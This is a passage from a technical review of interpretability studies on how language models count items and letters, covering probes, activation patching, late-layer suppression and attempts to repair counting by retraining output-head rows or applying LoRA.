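A model could combine information from all the items when it has to answer, or it could update a count at each item and read off the result. Hasani and colleagues first showed that the information is in the list, not in the question after it. For a list of nine, replacing the list's vectors with zeros lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.99, while zeroing the question's vectors lowered it by less than 0.01. Zeroing only the last item lowered that probability by 0.95 on average. Swapping vectors between lists supported the same conclusion, since the answer matched the list the vectors came from.

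They then copied the last two items of one list over the first two items of another. Suppose the first list has six apples and the second has four. If the model recomputes the count from all the items it can see, the third apple in the second list should still hold 3. If it adds one to the latest count, the third apple should hold 7 and the answer should be 8. When the question came before the list, Qwen2.5 gave the continued-count answer with probability 0.82 and Llama 3 with 0.70. Copying only the items reduced these figures to 0.58 and 0.17, and copying only the separators reduced them to 0.23 and 0.41, so both kinds of token carry part of the count.

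Hasani and colleagues conclude that the counter is memoryless, so each update depends only on the latest count. Copying a single item should then be enough to produce the predicted answer, but when they did this, that answer had a probability of 0.00 in Qwen2.5 and 0.03 in Llama 3. The first comma, which is also an exception in the CountScope readings, may contribute to this mismatch.

The second exception is prompts that put the question after the list. With this order, the probabilities for two copied items were only 0.10 and 0.00, yet both models counted repeated lists equally well in either order. The model processes the list before it reaches the question, so it may rely less on a running total and combine the items later. The evidence for a counter that updates item by item is therefore strong only when the question comes first.

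The model seems to report the largest count on any item, rather than the count on the last one. When the researchers copied the last item of a longer list into a shorter one, the answer tended to follow the longer list. When they copied the last item of a list of three into a list of eight, the answer tended to be 7, the largest count remaining. Softmax attention could pick out the largest count if its scores rise with the count, but the researchers did not identify a head that does this. The effect was again much weaker when the question came last.

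Dai and Fan obtained similar results in newer models. They left the text of a list unchanged but, from layer 5 or 8 onward, replaced the vectors of its last eight to twelve items with those from a list of another length. The models then processed more items, and the answer continued exactly from the copied count in 10 of 13 cases with gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 with gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 with gpt-oss-120b. Copying vectors from a list with the same count changed nothing.

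Both groups could also shift the count without copying whole vectors. Hasani and colleagues averaged the vectors at each list position across several fruits and took the difference between the averages for two positions. Adding the difference between the third and sixth positions to the vector for a third apple made the model treat that apple more like the sixth. Differences computed from fruits also produced the intended answer for animals in 68% of cases, so part of the representation does not depend on what the model counts.

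Dai and Fan shifted the count at all item positions from the middle layers onwards. This moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift in three of their six models, but had no effect in the other three. In the three models where the shift worked, random shifts of the same size had little effect. Editing the same direction at the final token of the prompt almost never changed an answer, even though a linear probe could decode the count there. In the three models where the shift worked, attention therefore seems to collect the count from the item positions in the middle layers, and later layers at the final token turn it into a number.

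### Whether larger counts need more layers

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, small counts appear in lower layers than large counts do. Hasani and colleagues ran CountScope with the recorded vectors only up to layer L and let the model compute the remaining layers. As they raised L from about 5 to 16, the decoded number rose from 1 to 9. They infer that a model's ability to count grows with its depth, and that this may explain why language models struggle with long lists.

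An item-by-item counter would produce this pattern. In each layer, the seventh apple can attend only to the sixth apple's state from the previous layer. If each update depends on the one before it, the seventh apple needs more layers than the sixth. The observed rise is about 1.4 layers per item, and at that rate Qwen2.5-7B would run out of layers at about 17 items. The study's lists end at nine items, so they do not test this prediction.

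The interventions show causally at which depth a vector is enough to produce each number. A limit on counting can only be inferred from this, since the researchers did not add, remove or repeat any layers. The internal vectors of high counts also lie closer together than those of low counts, much like the reciprocals that softmax produces. This could also explain the pattern, because the model may need more layers to distinguish 8 from 9 than 1 from 2.

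Other evidence suggests that models don't use a fixed number of layers per item. The one-block models of Behrens and colleagues learned to count to ten. All six of Dai and Fan's open models gave exact answers for at least 28 different counts, although gpt-oss-20b has only 24 layers. Llama-3.3-70B, with 80 layers, was exact for fewer than half as many counts as gemma-4-26b, with 30. These models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't show whether extra layers would help any one of them. But these results rule out a counter that always uses at least one layer per item.

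### What this says about attention and feed-forward layers

Hasani and colleagues copied entire residual-stream vectors, so their results show which tokens and layers contain the count, but not whether attention or feed-forward layers compute it.

Attention must bring information about the first six apples to the seventh, but either attention or a feed-forward layer could take the step from 6 to 7. An attention head might fetch the number 6 from the previous item, and a feed-forward layer might then replace it with 7. Or a set of heads might produce the new count directly, as the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do when their outputs add up to a curve. To tell which happens, researchers would have to copy the attention output and the feed-forward output at an item separately and see which one moves the count forward. Hasani and colleagues did not do this, and they note that a complete circuit is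 still missing.

### Counting objects in images

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied how individual attention heads affect counting in images. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that accepts images, which counted correctly 76% of the time on images of up to ten black dots. They made pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, then copied a single head's output from the model's run on one image into its run on the other. For 43 of the model's 784 heads (5.5%), this shifted the scores of the two answers by more than a chosen threshold.

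To find out what heads contribute, the researchers passed each head's output through a learned correction and the output head, and looked at the ten tokens with the highest scores. They describe four groups:

- Visual grounding heads, mostly in layer 1, attend to the objects, and their outputs decode to words for colours and shapes.
- Cross-modal routing heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attend to the image, and their outputs decode to numbers.
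- Counting aggregation heads, in late layers, largely ignore the image, and their outputs often decode to the final answer.
- Two awareness heads respond to the presence of any object and to the difficulty of the count.

These groups do not divide up the 43 heads. The researchers chose the visual grounding heads for the words they decode to, but they also required the routing and aggregation heads to have a large effect on the answer. They did not test feed-forward layers, so they could not tell whether one supplies the numbers that the aggregation heads collect.

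Che and colleagues argue that CountScope is a form of probing, and that probing is unreliable on simple artificial data because a linear probe can find the number of dots with over 99% accuracy before the language model has processed the image. This is a serious objection to linear probes but a weaker one to CountScope, where the model itself has to produce the number from the copied vector. Their other criticism, that CountScope does not identify components, is correct.

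The order of events is similar for text and images. Up to layer 15, changing the image tokens changed the answer. Between layers 15 and 22, this influence passed to the last token of the prompt. Dai and Fan's text models read the count from the item positions in the middle layers and form the answer in the late layers. Dai and Fan also found that the late directions that carry the answer do so when a model copies or looks up a number, so the late stage is not specific to counting.

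The early stages are less likely to carry over to lists. An image encoder lets every region attend to every other, so it can combine information about all the objects before the language model starts. Hasani and colleagues found that on larger images the background often carried the count better than the objects did, which has no obvious parallel in a list. It is still unknown whether the 43 heads also count words, but researchers could test this directly because Qwen2.5-VL also accepts text and got every repeated list right.

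### Count or position

In a list of identical items, the seventh item is also in seventh place, so an apparent count could be a position signal. A fixed table from token positions to counts can't explain all the results. Qwen2.5 counted well with and without commas, although the seventh apple is at about the 13th token of the list with commas and at the seventh without them. In the copying experiment, the third apple's number continued from the other list, although the apple's position had not changed. But the copied vectors may have encoded their place in their original list, which equals the count when all the items are identical.

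A better control makes an item's count differ from its position in the list. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) uses a list of nine apples and a banana, with the banana fifth, so the last apple is the tenth item but the ninth apple. Hasani and colleagues separated the two quantities further with lists such as two apples, three oranges and four peaches. If the last token of each group encoded its position in the list, CountScope should decode 2, 5 and 9. Across 500 such arrangements, it mostly decoded the count within the group, here 2, 3 and 4. This is good evidence that the vectors encode more than position.

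However, the count stored at an item can differ from the total needed to answer the question. If four more apples follow the two apples and three oranges, the count stored at the last apple is 4, although the list contains six apples. The count restarts after a long interruption but continues after a single different item. To report the total for an item scattered through the list, a model must therefore combine several partial counts or use some other method, and the study does not show which.

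Dai and Fan's mixed lists provide a second control because the number of target items and the total length vary independently. Linear probes could read each quantity separately, along nearly perpendicular directions. This is further evidence against a pure position signal, but it comes only from probes. Their experiments in which the answer followed a change in the count all used lists of identical items, where a shift in count is also a shift in position.

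## Correct counts that late layers override

After a model forms a running count in its middle layers, later layers still have to turn it into a number at the last position. Two studies from 2026 argue that small open models often fail at this step because late layers, mainly feed-forward layers, replace the correct internal count with a wrong number.

### Letters in words

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning. The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, so random guessing would score 33%, and most models did little better. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" to almost every prompt. Llama-3.2-3B gave each of the three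 answers about equally often, regardless of the word.

The researchers then trained a linear probe for each letter and layer to predict how often the letter occurs in a word. No word appeared in both the training and the test data. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy depended on which position's vector the probe received:

| Position | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Count within that token | Above 90% in the early layers |
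| Last token of the word | Count within the whole word | Above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt, where the model answers | Count within the whole word | Below 80% |

In the other models, too, accuracy at the word was above 80% in most layers. Some of this information never reaches the end of the prompt, which suggests a failure in attention, since attention has to carry it there.

To find the heads responsible for the transfer, Datta and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ in the word or the letter, such as prompts to count the a's in "apple" and in "ada". They copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other. Most effects were below 5% of the difference between the two runs and were scattered over many layers. The few heads with larger effects had no recognisable attention pattern. No single head seems to specialise in carrying the count, but several heads might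 carry it together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, only the sum of many heads gives an accurate character count.

For the late layers, the researchers used the logit lens. They tracked the gap between the probability of the model's wrong answer and the probability of the correct one, and treated any increase in this gap as suppression of the correct answer. The average increases, in percentage points, were:

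| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, second-to-last block | 4 | Negligible |
| Attention, last block | 9 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward layer, last block | 8 | 7.5 |

In Llama, almost all of the increase comes from the last feed-forward layer. In Qwen, the last attention layer contributes slightly more than the feed-forward layer after it. Larger and instruction-tuned versions have similar profiles.

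These figures come from about 100 prompts that the models answered wrongly. The gap must be positive at the end there, because the model's answer is the most probable token. If earlier layers give little probability to any number, the gap starts near zero and has to grow late in the network. It can grow even while the correct answer becomes more likely. For example, if the wrong answer rises from 2% to 50% and the correct one from 1% to 30%, the gap grows by 19 points.

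A general preference for one answer would have the same effect. In a model that always answers "1", a component that favours "1" suppresses the correct answer when it is 2 or 3, and supports it when it is 1. Datta and colleagues also say that the late layers amplify such simple strategies. Measuring the same components on correctly answered prompts would show how much of the effect comes from such a preference.

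Activation patching adds only weak support. One attention head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the scores in the wrong direction, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs. The paper assigns this head to the last layer but labels it as layer 32 of a 36-layer model, so it is probably not part of the last attention layer in the table.

### Repeated words

Venkatesh, in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, examined a simpler task and traced the wrong answer to particular feed-forward layers. The prompts asked five instruction-tuned models how often "apple" appears in a list or, if all the words were different, how many words the list contains. The models answered:

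| Model | Ten apples, spaces | Ten apples, commas | Nine apples and a banana, spaces | Ten different words, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The models always chose the most probable token, so running each prompt with ten random seeds gave the same answer every time and added no evidence. Every entry is therefore based on a single prompt. Commas, line breaks and vertical bars each restored the correct answer in Llama-3.2-3B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper's main table shows that commas restored the correct answer, but its appendix reports that no separator did.

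Venkatesh trained linear probes on 13 prompts with 3 to 15 apples, using the vector at each prompt's last token. In the three models that miscounted ten apples, the probes predicted the number of apples with an R² of 0.95 to 0.997 at the layers where the wrong answer formed. The decisive feed-forward layers were 85% to 93% of the way through each model.

The logit lens, applied to the same position, identifies the number from 1 to 19 with the highest score. In Llama-3.2-1B, with a list of ten apples, that number changes in layer 14 of 16:

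1. Before attention, the leading number is 12.
2. After attention, it is still 12.
3. After the feed-forward layer, it is 8, and it remains 8 until the end.

From layer 14 on, 10 is among the five most probable tokens but never ranks first. When the list contains ten different words, the feed-forward layer in layer 16 moves 10 to first place, and the model answers correctly. Feed-forward layers therefore produce both right and wrong answers.

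In this example, the number that 8 replaces is also wrong. The same holds at other list lengths:

| Number of apples | Before attention | After attention | After the feed-forward layer | Final answer without the feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | 5 | 5 | Not tested |
| 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 16 |

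The leading number before attention is 12 for every list, even though a probe can predict the number of apples almost perfectly at this depth. This can happen if the probe uses directions that the output head hardly responds to, a mismatch that *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports in other small models. In that case, the feed-forward layer is failing to convert the information into a number, rather than replacing a correct answer.

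### Removing the late layer

When Venkatesh set the output of this feed-forward layer to zero, the answer was never right (last column of the table). With eight apples, removing the layer turned a correct 8 into a 7. With nine to eleven apples, the answer stayed at 8, so other layers can produce the 8 without this one.

The layer hides some information about the list's length. The model normally answers 8 for all lists of 8 to 15 apples, but when the layer's output is zeroed, its answers rise from 7 to 16 as the list gets longer. The remaining signal is too coarse for exact counting, although zeroing the output may itself cause some of the errors.

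The evidence for an override is stronger in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. For ten apples, the feed-forward layer in layer 22 makes 14 the leading number, layer 24 changes it to the correct 10, and the feed-forward layer in layer 26 changes it back to 14. Venkatesh removed the feed-forward layer in layer 26 in two ways, by setting its output to zero and by replacing it with its average output on lists of different words.

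| Number of apples | Leading number before layer 26 | After its feed-forward layer | Answer with output set to zero | Answer with average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 7 | – | – |
| 8 | – | – | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | – | – | 14 | 14 |

Both methods raised the correct answer's score relative to the wrong one for every list. With the average output, the model counted 8, 9 and 11 apples correctly and was off by one for 10, 12 and 15. An average contains no information about the particular list, so the differences between these answers must come from the rest of the model. This is good causal evidence that the 3B model holds usable information about the list and that this feed-forward layer interferes with it.

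The leading numbers are less convincing evidence of an override. Before layer 26 they rise from 6 to 10 and then stop, and they are correct only for the list of ten. For seven apples, the feed-forward layer corrects 6 to 7.

The feed-forward layer's effect also depends on the format of the list. When spaces separated the items, the layer hindered counting by raising the score of 14 relative to that of 10 by 1.75. It helped when the separators were commas, line breaks or vertical bars, lowering the relative score of 14 by 2.1 to 4.1. Venkatesh interprets this as a learned association between lists of repeated words and a particular number. In the 1B model, repeated words and letters all led to 8, but repeated digits did not. The model counted ten 0s and ten 1s correctly and gave 9 for ten 7s.

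Small changes in wording also changed the 3B model's answer. Across five phrasings of the question, it gave the correct answer, 10, twice, 8 twice and 14 once. In one of the two correct cases, 8 still ranked highest after layer 26, and only the last two layers changed the answer to 10. Layer 26 explains the error only for the original wording, so a full explanation would have to cover these cases too.

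### The role of attention

Venkatesh concludes that attention does not explain the failures, because the last token spreads its attention over ten apples much as it does over nine apples and a banana. But all five models also gave the wrong answer for the list with the banana, so the similarity cannot rule out a problem with attention that affects both lists.

The comparison also leaves out the start token. Venkatesh measured only how attention was distributed among the words in the list, but in the hand-built designs the start token's share of attention encodes the count. A test of whether attention passes on the count would have to measure how that share changes with the length of the list.

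In the study of letters, probe accuracy is lower at the end of the prompt, which is direct evidence of a problem before the last layers. Poor transfer and a late preference for certain answers may also reinforce each other, since a weak signal is easier to override. Neither study estimates how many errors would remain if attention passed on the count perfectly.

### Late changes in other models

The two studies attribute the suppression of correct counts in Llama-3.2-3B to different components. Datta and colleagues attribute it to the last feed-forward layer, and Venkatesh to the feed-forward layers in layers 22 and 26 of 28. One study used the base model and the other the instruction-tuned version, and the tasks also differ. Both find the effect late in the network, but that is where one would expect the final choice of a number to be visible.

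Larger models provide better evidence that a correct number can lead in the middle layers and be overtaken later. Ait Hou and colleagues examined lists of 11, 13 and 15 words that Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B had miscounted. They supplied the first digit, "1", and used the logit lens to track the models' predictions for the second digit across layers. In all three models, the correct digit led at intermediate depth, but by the end the wrong digit had an average probability of 77% to 92%. The wrong digit was bound to win in the end because the researchers chose miscounted lists, but that choice did not guarantee the correct digit's earlier lead. The models' wrong answers followed different patterns, so the late change may not have the same cause in each.

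Dai and Fan found a related change in six newer open models given lists of identical items. Just beyond the length at which a model loses count, a probe at the earliest layer they examined still gave higher values for longer lists, but a probe at the last layer gave lower values in all six models. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports a similar order in four vision-language models. Probes for the true number of objects stopped improving in earlier layers, while probes for the model's own answer were most accurate near the last layer.

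### Count, length or position

These claims of a hidden count all depend on what the probes detect. In the 13 prompts with identical words, each added apple increases the number of apples, the number of items, the length of the prompt and the position of its last token by one. A probe that predicts any of these therefore predicts the others equally well.

A model can get the length without comparing words, because the start token's share of evenly spread attention shrinks as the prompt grows. The probe results in Llama-3.2-1B fit this explanation. R² is −0.17 at the embedding, where the last token's representation is the same in every prompt, and above 0.99 after the first layer. But a single layer can also count matching tokens, so the early rise in R² doesn't rule out that the model is counting them.

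Venkatesh notes that the probes were more accurate for repeated words than for different words. In some middle layers, the average error was 0.09 to 0.25 items for repeated words and 0.29 to 0.52 for different words. Venkatesh takes this as a sign that the 1B model encodes the count more precisely for repeated words, the condition in which it answers wrongly. But the prompts with repeated words differ from one another only in length, whereas those with different words also differ in their last words, which would make either the count or the length harder to predict.

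The test was also easy to pass. Each probe was trained on 12 prompts and tested on the one left out, which usually fell between two training lengths, so any quantity that changes smoothly with length would do well. Ait Hou and colleagues show that a probe can pass this kind of test and still fail on lengths beyond its training range. Their probe on Qwen2.5-32B was right more than 70% of the time for lists of 11 to 14 words when they left out one length at a time. When they trained it only on lists of 3 to 10 words, it predicted about 9.9 for every longer list and was never right. Their common words were mostly single tokens, so length and position coincide in that experiment as well.

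In the list with nine apples and a banana, the number of apples differs from the number of items. Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, the number of items, so its correct answer for ten apples may also have been the length of the list. Venkatesh treats this case as a failure to notice the banana. Some layers gave the banana two to four times as much attention as an apple, but this had no effect on the answer. The probes were trained only on lists of identical words and lists of different words, so there are no probe results for a list where the two numbers differ.

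Dai and Fan's mixed lists, in which count and length vary independently, do provide such a test. The probe trained on identical items did not work on them. It may have failed because it had learned to detect length, but it could also have failed because the model encodes the count differently in mixed lists.

Probes trained on the mixed lists themselves gave the exact count in only 19% to 29% of cases, which is much less precise than an R² above 0.99 suggests. They were more accurate than the model's own answers in three of the six models and less accurate in the other three. When the count differs from the list's length, there is much less evidence that the model represents an exact count but fails to output it.

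The model also may not use what a probe finds at the last token. At the last layer, Dai and Fan copied everything except the probe's direction from one run into another with a different count. The first run's answer carried over in all 20 trials for each model (or its first digit did, for models that split numbers into digits). Copying the direction alone never had this effect. The lists were short enough for the models to count reliably, so a late override is unlikely to explain why copying the direction alone failed. Their models are much larger than Venkatesh's, but the result shows that a nearly perfect probe can track a direction that has no effect on the answer.

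### Shortcuts in words

The count of a letter in a word does not coincide with the word's position in the prompt, but a probe for this count can use the word's length, because words with three e's are usually longer than words with one. Datta and colleagues argue that training and testing on different words makes further controls unnecessary. This prevents the probe from memorising whole words, but it does not remove the link between length and count. Different words can also end in the same token, such as "ness", whose letters the probe can learn.

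*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes in 16 open models do better than such shortcuts. It compared the probes with predictors that had access only to the letter in question and simple properties of the word, such as its length and letters. On an ordinary letter-counting task, the probes at the end of the prompt beat these predictors in only 2 of the 16 models.

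Even after the researchers matched the words by length, the number of repeated letters alone still predicted the count with 59% accuracy, since a word without repeated letters can only give a count of one. The queried letter alone predicted it with 46% accuracy, because about half of the questions with the answer 3 asked about e. The researchers then used only words with exactly two repeated letters and balanced the letters in the questions. After these changes, the probes beat the simple predictors in 14 of 16 models when the prompt included three worked examples.

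Letter counts are therefore present in most of these models, but on the redesigned tasks the probes were only about 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. The probes were also trained on hundreds of labelled examples, whereas the models were given three. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, so a probe could not use the queried letter to predict the count, but it could still use length. Their accuracy of 80% may well be far above what length alone would give, but without a baseline the difference is unknown.

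A probe can assemble a count from stored spelling even if the model never does, so probe accuracy at the word also does not show that the model has worked out an answer. Acharya and colleagues found that a word's tokens contain information about its letters even in a sentence with no question about them. For the first, last and most frequent letter, about 70% of this information was already in the token embeddings. On the redesigned letter-counting task, probes at the end of the prompt kept about half of their advantage over the simple predictors when there was no question.

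### A decisive control

To establish an override, an experiment would have to separate the count from everything that normally changes with it, and then show that the model can use the count once the late layer no longer interferes. Neither Datta and colleagues nor Venkatesh did both. For lists, the experiment could work as follows:

1. Build lists in which the number of apples, the number of items and the number of tokens vary independently, and put texts of different lengths before them so that position varies too.
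2. Train a probe for the number of apples on some combinations and test it on others.
3. Choose two lists of twelve items in prompts of equal length, one with five apples and one with nine. Just before the suspected feed-forward layer, copy only the probe's direction from the nine-apple run into the five-apple run.
4. Complete the five-apple run twice, once with the feed-forward layer intact and once with its average output.

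| Answer with the layer intact | Answer with its average output | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does not follow the copied count | Moves from 5 to 9 | The layer overrides a usable count |
| Does not follow the copied count | Does not follow the copied count | The model does not use this direction, or other layers also block it |
| Moves towards 9 | Moves towards 9 | The layer does not block the count |

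A random direction of the same size would serve as a control for the copy. The experiment would also need many prompts and several phrasings, because Llama-3.2-3B's answers changed with the wording.

A simpler test would skip the probe and repeat the replacement that worked in Llama-3.2-3B on the two lists of twelve items. If the answers moved close to 5 and 9, the late layer would have been hiding a count, but if both moved close to 12, it would have been hiding the length of the list.

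The equivalent for letters is to ask about different letters in the same word. "Banana" contains one b, two n's and three a's, so the correct answer changes while the word, its length and its tokens stay the same. A probe that gets all three answers right cannot be relying on the word alone. Every letter would have to appear equally often with each count across the set of words. Otherwise, the probe could learn that questions about a usually have higher answers than questions about b.

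## Attempts to repair counting by changing one component

Another way to look for the fault is to change one component and check whether the model then counts correctly. Researchers have changed the output head, attention and late feed-forward layers. Each kind of change corrected some answers, but a change can do this without removing the cause of the error.

Suppose that the wrong digit's score is 1.0 higher than the correct digit's, and that a late feed-forward layer contributes 0.8 of that difference. Removing the layer's output still leaves the wrong digit ahead by 0.2. Multiplying the output by −0.5 shifts the difference by 1.2, so the correct digit wins, even though the layer caused only part of the error. A layer that did not contribute to the error could also make the correct digit win if researchers trained it to favour that digit by more than 1.0.

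Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found such a case in a study of truthful answers. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a model with 7 billion parameters. Training an edit at those heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning attention throughout the network did, but the same training at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. Of 24 heads tested individually, five were each enough alone, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had reported a similar mismatch for stored facts, where the results of tracing a fact to a location were unrelated to how well edits there worked.

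### The angle between the count and the digits

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Gabriel Garcia argues that models compute the count correctly but store it in a direction the output head does not respond to. Garcia tested Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-8B. A typical prompt contains a short passage and asks how many cats it mentions. The number of cats, the number of other animals and the length of the passage vary independently, so these probes are less likely to measure length instead of count, which is a problem in the studies of repeated words.

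The output head has one row of d numbers for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final vector. When Garcia compared only the scores of the digits 1 to 9, the highest-scoring digit was correct for 13.7% of prompts. A linear probe's output, rounded to the nearest whole number, was correct for 98.7%. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the rows for number tokens, with a cosine that averaged 0.016 and stayed at or below 0.032 in every layer.

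Cosines this small are normal in thousands of dimensions. With d = 4,096, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 0.016, so about 96% of random pairs would also have a cosine below 0.032 in absolute value. The measurement shows that the count direction has no special alignment with the digits, but the output head could still use it, because scores depend on lengths as well as angles. The final normalisation gives the vector a length of about 64 before any learned scaling, and the digit rows have an average length of 1.455. If two digit rows of average length have cosines of 0.03 and −0.03 with the count direction, moving the vector 20 units along that direction changes the gap between their scores by 20 × 1.455 × 0.06, or about 1.7, which multiplies the odds between the two digits by almost six.

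Two of Garcia's results show that a small cosine does not predict failure. On varied everyday prompts, Qwen3-8B counted correctly 88.7% of the time, although the cosine was 0.015. When Garcia retrained the digit rows on counting examples, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 51.5%, while the cosine rose from 0.007 to only 0.028, still within the range Garcia calls nearly orthogonal.

The result also depends on how one defines the count direction. The difference between the average vectors for different counts had a cosine of 0.038, about three times the average for random directions. A probe that predicts the model's own next token reached 0.115. This shows that alignment is possible in so many dimensions, but that probe would be expected to align because the output head selects the next token.

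Garcia attributes the weak alignment to the training text. Training moves each digit's row towards the vectors that precede that digit, and most digits in text belong to dates, ordinals and numbered lists. Retraining the rows on sums such as "3+4=7" left the cosine almost unchanged and lowered counting accuracy to 18%. This supports the idea that the rows need counting examples, not just more digits.

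### Retraining nine rows of the output head

For the main repair, Garcia retrained only the rows for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 36,864 parameters. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy in three tests. The first takes the highest-scoring of the nine digits as the answer, the second takes the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary, and the third lets the model write freely and takes the first number it writes.

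| Change | Best digit | Best token | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0% | 7.2% |
| Digit rows three times as long | – | 26.5% | – |
| Nine rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0% |
| Low-rank update of attention queries and values | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

Retraining these rows amounts to training a linear probe with nine outputs on the final vector. Its success confirms that the count can be read linearly from that vector, as other probes had already shown. This does not show that the original rows caused the error, because an earlier layer may have failed to move the count into a direction that those rows use.

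The 0% in free generation is more likely a result of the training method than a sign that changing the output head is not enough. Garcia trained one set of rows to rank the correct digit above the other digits, and a second set to rank it above all other tokens as well. The 0% comes from the first set and the 60.3% from the second. Greedy generation starts with the highest-scoring token, so a model with the second set must begin with the correct digit about 60% of the time on the same prompts. In one test of free generation, the original model produced a digit within eight tokens for nearly every prompt and was right 25.5% of the time, while the model with the first set never produced a digit.

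The remaining errors are also hard to interpret. With the retrained rows, accuracy was 92% for a count of 1, fell to 31% for 7 and rose again to 72% for 9. Garcia attributes this to competition from non-digit tokens, but the test excluded all such tokens. Another possible explanation is that the output scores depend on a single count direction. A middle digit such as 7 could then score highest only in a narrow interval between 6 and 8, whereas 1 and 9 have competition from one side only.

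The repair also does not transfer between prompt formats. Output-head rows trained on the synthetic passages lowered accuracy on chat-style prompts from 91% to 45.6%. The count directions for synthetic and everyday prompts were nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.114). The new rows therefore fit one kind of prompt and do not correct a general fault in the output head.

Other groups have reported similar gains. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, also find that digit directions are perpendicular to the count, and restore single-digit counting by up to 80% in six models with a small update to the output head. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, retrained only the output layer of models that count objects in images, and raised accuracy by up to 21%. They trained on ten kinds of object and tested on 24 others,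 so the repair was not specific to the training objects. Both results have the same limit as the nine rows, because a retrained output layer can compensate for a fault earlier in the model.

Steering changes a model's internal vector but not its weights. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* takes the probe's direction for the correct number of objects, subtracts the direction for the model's answer, and adds the result to an intermediate layer. This raised accuracy on all four synthetic datasets, while random directions lowered it. The direction can therefore influence the answer, but the method requires the correct count in advance. When the model is already right, the two directions are identical and their difference is zero, so steering has little chance of spoiling the answer, whereas a random vector can spoil it.

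### Updating attention or feed-forward layers

Garcia obtained the best results in free generation with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced as a cheap alternative to retraining a whole model. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. This study uses rank 16, at which B and A together have only 131,072 entries for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The method trains 7.67 million numbers when applied to the query and value matrices in all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B.

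The 83.1% in free generation is an average over five runs that mixed animal counting with letter counting and addition, with results from 71.5% to 89.0%. Three runs on animal counting alone reached 94.5% to 97.0%.

Part of this gain probably comes from a change in answer format. The original model's most probable next token was not a digit for any of the 600 test prompts, often because it was about to write a sentence or start reasoning. The unmodified model's accuracy in free generation on this task therefore depends heavily on the test, ranging from 0.1% to 38.8% across Garcia's protocols, which differ in prompt format and the number of tokens allowed. A repair that only taught the model to answer immediately with a digit could raise its score without improving its counting.

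The LoRA update did more than that, raising accuracy among the nine digits from 13.7% to 96.0%. It also made the count in the last layer easier to decode, and the R² of a probe there rose from 0.974 to 0.998. If counts are spread evenly from 1 to 9, these values correspond to typical errors of about 0.4 and 0.1. With an error of 0.4, rounding gives the wrong digit in roughly a fifth of cases. Some precision was therefore missing before the output head, which does not fit the view that the model has a perfect count and only the readout is faulty.

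Garcia then compared low-rank updates in different places, including the feed-forward layers. The last column gives the correct digit's rank among all tokens, as measured by the logit lens at the end of the prompt.

| Updated matrices | Correct in free generation | Rank of correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 96.0% | 3,384 |
| Attention output | 87.0% | 22 |
| Attention values | 68.0% | 229 |
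| Attention queries | 67.0% | 14 |
| Attention queries and values | 63.5% | 9 |
| Attention keys | 49.5% | 1 |

Feed-forward updates did best by a wide margin. Garcia nevertheless recommends updating queries and values, arguing that this makes the count more readable to the output head, while feed-forward updates only add general capacity. The table gives little support for this distinction. Key updates produced the best rank but the worst accuracy. A model that answers correctly 96% of the time must rank the correct digit first when it writes the number, so a rank of 3,384 at the end of the prompt probably means that the model writes another token, such as a space, before the number.

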